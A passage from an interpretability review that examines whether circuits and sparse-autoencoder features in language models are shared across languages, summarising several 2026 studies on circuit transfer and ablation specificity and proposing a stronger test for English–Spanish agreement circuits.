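Wu and colleagues' work on agreement circuits in GPT-2 small suggested that a model can use several circuits for the same task within one language. Franco and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each prompt in the indirect object identification (IOI) task and grouped the circuits by similarity. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups, depending on whether the recipient's name came before or after the giver's. In Pythia-160M, the groups depended mainly on the wording of the prompt.

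In GPT-2 small, name mover head 9.9 does the same job whether the recipient's name comes first or second, but it responds to different information in each case. When the name comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and head 9.9 uses this to find the answer. That cue can't work when the recipient comes first, so the head relies on more general signals about parallel structure. These details are tentative because a language model wrote the descriptions of the signals, and only 63% of the signals tested in GPT-2 small had descriptions that fitted them reliably better than random text.

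In the multilingual version, Franco and colleagues compared prompts with the same name order and wording across languages. Circuits differed more between languages that were less similar in grammar, with a correlation of 0.83 in mGPT and 0.80 in Gemma-2 2B. With only six pairs of languages, the 95% confidence interval for the mGPT correlation would run from about 0.06 to 0.98 even if the pairs were independent.

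Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether circuits transfer between versions of one task. They used GPT-2 small and two instruction-tuned models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The versions varied in complexity, sentence structure or subject matter. For each pair, the researchers found a circuit on one version and ran it alone on the other. They counted a failure when it did worse than the second version's own circuit by more than the estimated noise:

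| Result | Pairs of versions | Median Jaccard score |
|---|---|---|
| Both circuits transfer | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one transfers | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither transfers | 7 | 0.45 |

Overlap therefore did not distinguish pairs that transfer both ways from pairs that transfer one way. Some transfer failures were large. One task lists objects and the boxes they are in, then asks what a particular box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

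These results are consistent with the evidence from Pythia. Rai and colleagues included a similar copying task, and its circuits transferred both ways in all nine comparisons. Most of the failed transfers came from changes to the structure or content of other tasks. Rai and colleagues didn't vary language either, but translation can change the order of the relevant words and the distance between them, so it is more like their variations than a change in word frequency. An English–Spanish comparison therefore needs prompts with matching structure.

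#### One circuit containing two mechanisms

Rai and colleagues also searched for one circuit on an equal mixture of arithmetic and the box task in Llama-3.1-8B. These are the faithfulness scores:

| Circuit found on | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit worked on both tasks, although neither single-task circuit worked on the other task. Only 28% of the mixed circuit's connections were in both single-task circuits, while 15% were only in the arithmetic circuit and 55% were only in the box circuit. The search had combined two mechanisms, and the high faithfulness scores did not reveal this.

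If researchers mix English and Chinese prompts and find one circuit that works for both, that circuit might contain separate English and Chinese mechanisms. To tell whether the languages share a mechanism, they need to find a circuit for each language separately and then test each circuit on the other language.

### Components that serve many tasks

High overlap may come from general-purpose components, as the baseline of 0.48 in the comparison of English and Chinese IOI suggested. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, from May 2026, reports a more direct test on six tasks, including addition, IOI and school science questions. The five models had between 2 and 4 billion parameters. The researchers removed each task's circuit and measured the damage to every task:

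specificity gap for task A = accuracy lost on A without A's circuit − average accuracy lost on A without another task's circuit

For example, if removing the IOI circuit lowers a model's IOI score by 50 points and removing the circuits for other tasks lowers it by 48, the gap is only 2 points. The IOI circuit would be important for IOI, but hardly more so than the others.

For circuits made of attention heads and whole MLPs, removing another task's circuit did almost as much harm as removing the task's own. The average gap was 0.7 points with one way of scoring components and 5.4 with another. For circuits made of individual MLP neurons, the gaps were 29.4 and 26.8 points.

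Neurons are more specific to a task than heads and MLPs, but much less consistent from one example to the next. The researchers took the neurons that were important in at least half of a task's examples and measured how much of each example's circuit they covered. The median coverage was 3.9% with the first scoring method, compared with 88.6% for heads and MLPs. Two languages could therefore share few neurons because the important neurons vary so much between sentences, even within English.

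The scoring method affected the circuits more than the task did. Circuits found by two methods on the same task had an average Jaccard score of 0.23 for heads and MLPs, while circuits found by one of those methods on two different tasks scored 0.56. If one group mapped a task's circuit in English and another mapped it in Spanish with a different method, the two circuits could look less alike than circuits for different tasks.

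These results apply less directly to studies of attention heads alone. In Llama-3.2-3B, the first method found 17 components common to all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLPs. Removing a whole MLP is likely to damage many tasks at once. But the other three components, which are attention heads, also seem to have general roles. One attends mostly to the start of the text, and the other two attend to relevant words whatever the task.

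Some task-specific components do exist. For addition, removing only the components unique to its circuit eliminated 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. The same test found no comparable set for any other task.

The researchers didn't compare languages, so this too is an inference. If removing an English agreement circuit also damages Spanish agreement, the two languages may share an agreement mechanism, or the circuit may consist mainly of parts that every task needs. Zhang and colleagues removed the same copy heads in English and Chinese, and Lu and colleagues removed English recall heads when testing other languages. Measuring how much these removals harm unrelated tasks would help distinguish the two explanations.

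### Shared features with different values

Features are more specific than whole heads or MLPs, but even when two languages activate many of the same features, a feature's value in one language might not work in the other. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (Bogdanov and Huang, 2026) tested this in five models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, using school mathematics problems that each model had solved correctly in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese.

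A sparse autoencoder described the model's state with 128 active features. For each pair of languages, the researchers lined up the two solutions by counting back from the end. They then took the features active in both and gave them the values from the other language:

new state = old state + sum over shared features of (other language's value − own value) × feature direction

For example, if a feature has a value of 2 in the French solution and 5 in the English one, the swap adds 3 times the feature's direction to the French state. The swap doesn't change features that are active in only one language. The researchers then checked whether the model's top prediction changed just before the final answer.

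Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B were at opposite extremes. The ranges below cover the layers tested:

| Model | Active features shared between languages | Swaps that changed the top prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% | 18–63% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% | 9–18% |

Swapping shared features in Gemma produced a disruption rate of about 32%, averaged across layers. The rate was higher than in Llama, but each Gemma swap changed over 110 features, compared with about seven in Llama. The disruption per shared feature was similar in the two models, so Gemma's features seem to be about as interchangeable as Llama's.

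A changed prediction may also leave the final answer the same. Bogdanov and Huang had the model predict only the next token, so the new token could have been another way of introducing the same number.

#### The missing baseline

Bogdanov and Huang compared these swaps with two controls. In one Gemma layer, values from the same problem in another language caused a disruption of 0.0088 per feature, compared with 0.0081 for values from a different problem and 0.0645 for shuffled values. The shared features therefore have roughly compatible values across languages, but they don't seem to carry much information about the particular problem. In the other models, values from a different problem were usually more disruptive than values from the same problem in another language.

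The features shared most consistently also had little to do with arithmetic. They responded to the punctuation at the end of an answer, to words such as "is" that introduce it, or to the start of a reasoning step. A model can share these features across languages whether or not it does the calculation the same way in each.

The comparison within one language is a more serious problem. Bogdanov and Huang had only one solution per problem in each language and used it as both source and target, so the swap necessarily changed nothing. Two different English solutions to one problem would also have different words at the same distance from the end, and swapping features between them might be just as disruptive as swapping between English and French. Without a swap between different solutions in the same language, the experiment can't show how much of the disruption comes from the language.

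#### Raising similarity without making features interchangeable

The researchers also trained a second autoencoder to give similar features to solutions of the same problem, including solutions in different languages. This increased the measured similarity between languages in nearly every layer of every model. In the two Qwen models, it also made swaps less disruptive per feature in all 25 layers tested. In Gemma, swaps became more disruptive in all 16 layers tested, so a method can increase measured similarity without making the features easier to exchange.

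Rahbar found a similar mismatch in the 17-language study of verb agreement. The classifiers became less accurate in other languages as grammatical distance increased (r = −0.66), but the effect of steering with the classifiers' directions didn't follow distance in the same way. A classifier's accuracy in another language is therefore a poor guide to how strongly steering with its direction will affect the model in that language.

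### A stronger test for a shared circuit

Together, these problems suggest what a convincing test would need. For agreement in English and Spanish, it could work like this:

1. Find the circuit at least three times in each language, with new sentences each time. The overlap between two English circuits, and between two Spanish ones, shows how similar English and Spanish could look if they used the same mechanism.
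2. Find a circuit of the same size for an unrelated task, using the same method. This shows how much of the result comes from general-purpose components.
3. Run the English circuit alone on Spanish sentences, and the Spanish circuit alone on English ones, keeping only the selected connections.
4. Swap the signal for the subject's number between the languages, in both directions.

In the third step, the rest of the model should receive activations from the other sentence in the Spanish minimal pair. This removes the information about grammatical number but keeps the components that make the model write Spanish working. Setting everything else to zero would disable those components too, so the English circuit could fail even if its agreement mechanism worked in Spanish.

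The faithfulness scores could then give a single measure of transfer:

transfer score = (English circuit − control circuit) / (second Spanish circuit − control circuit)

All three circuits run on the same new Spanish sentences. If the English circuit scores 0.80, the second Spanish circuit 0.88 and the control circuit 0.30, the transfer score is (0.80 − 0.30) / (0.88 − 0.30), or about 0.86. A score near 1 means the English circuit works about as well as one found in Spanish, and a score near 0 means it does no better than a circuit for another task.

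The fourth step is necessary because the third doesn't test whether the signals are the same in both languages. When the English circuit runs on a Spanish sentence, its heads still receive Spanish inputs, so a head that writes "plural" differently in each language could still help in both. The swap should take place before the model has chosen a verb, because a swap in the last layer might simply replace a Spanish verb with an English one.

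Testing transfer in both directions matters because one circuit may contain more than the other. In the comparison of task versions, circuits most often transferred in only one direction. The circuits should also be about the same size, since a larger circuit can transfer better just by including more of the model.

### Which studies ran these tests

| Study | Repeated within a language | Comparison with something unrelated | English circuit alone in another language | Swaps between languages |
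|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, IOI | No | English verb tense | No | No |
| Ferrando and Costa-jussà, agreement | No | No | No | English to Spanish only |
| Gidi and colleagues, conjugation | No | No other task, but four languages without conjugation | No | No |
| Boguraev and colleagues, three constructions | New sentences in the training language | Other constructions and unrelated words | No | Yes, in both directions |
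| Kryvosheieva and colleagues, agreement | Yes, in English, Russian and Chinese | Other grammatical phenomena | No | No |
| Lindsey and colleagues, antonyms | No | Unrelated paragraphs, for feature counts only | No | Task features from English only |
| Franco and colleagues, IOI | Yes, one circuit per prompt | No | No | No |
| Bogdanov and Huang, mathematics | No | A different problem | No | Yes, but no separate results for each direction |

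Gidi and colleagues patched both ways, but only between two verb forms in the same language. Boguraev and colleagues come closest to the full test, but they tested trained directions and didn't identify the circuits that produce or read them.

None of these studies ran an English circuit alone in another language. The computing time required may be one reason. Bayat Makou and colleagues used about 736 hours of GPU time for the 75 copying circuits, or nearly ten hours each, on models with at most 1.4 billion parameters. Three circuits in each of 29 languages would mean 87 circuits for one task in one model. Testing a few pairs, such as English with Spanish, Turkish and Hindi, would take much less time.

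### What the results would mean

| Result | What it would suggest about the English circuit |
|---|---|
| It works in Spanish, the control fails, and swaps work in both directions | It is general across these two languages, and interventions on it should usually carry over |
| It works in Spanish but overlaps little with the Spanish circuit | The model has several routes for the same computation, or the search picks different connections each time |
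| It works in Spanish, but so does the control | It consists largely of general-purpose components |
| It works in Spanish, but swaps fail | The languages share components but use different signals, so a steering direction from English may fail |
| It works in Spanish, but the Spanish circuit fails in English | It may contain the Spanish mechanism and something more that English needs |
| It fails in Spanish, but the Spanish circuit works in English | It may lack something that Spanish needs |
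| Both circuits fail in the other language but work on new sentences in their own | The languages probably use different mechanisms for at least part of the task |
| It fails even on new English sentences | The search was unreliable, so the result says nothing about Spanish |

These interpretations apply only to the languages, sentences and model tested. A circuit found in English that also works in Spanish might still fail in Turkish, or in Spanish sentences with a different structure.

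Intermediate scores could be especially useful for locating where the languages differ. In Gemma 2B, for example, the last MLP matters more for Spanish agreement than for English. Suppose the English circuit had a transfer score of 0.6, and adding the connections to and from that MLP raised the score to 0.9. Much of the difference between the languages would lie in how the model turns the subject's number into a Spanish verb. If adding the MLP made no difference, researchers would need to look earlier in the model, perhaps at how it identifies the subject's number from Spanish articles and nouns.
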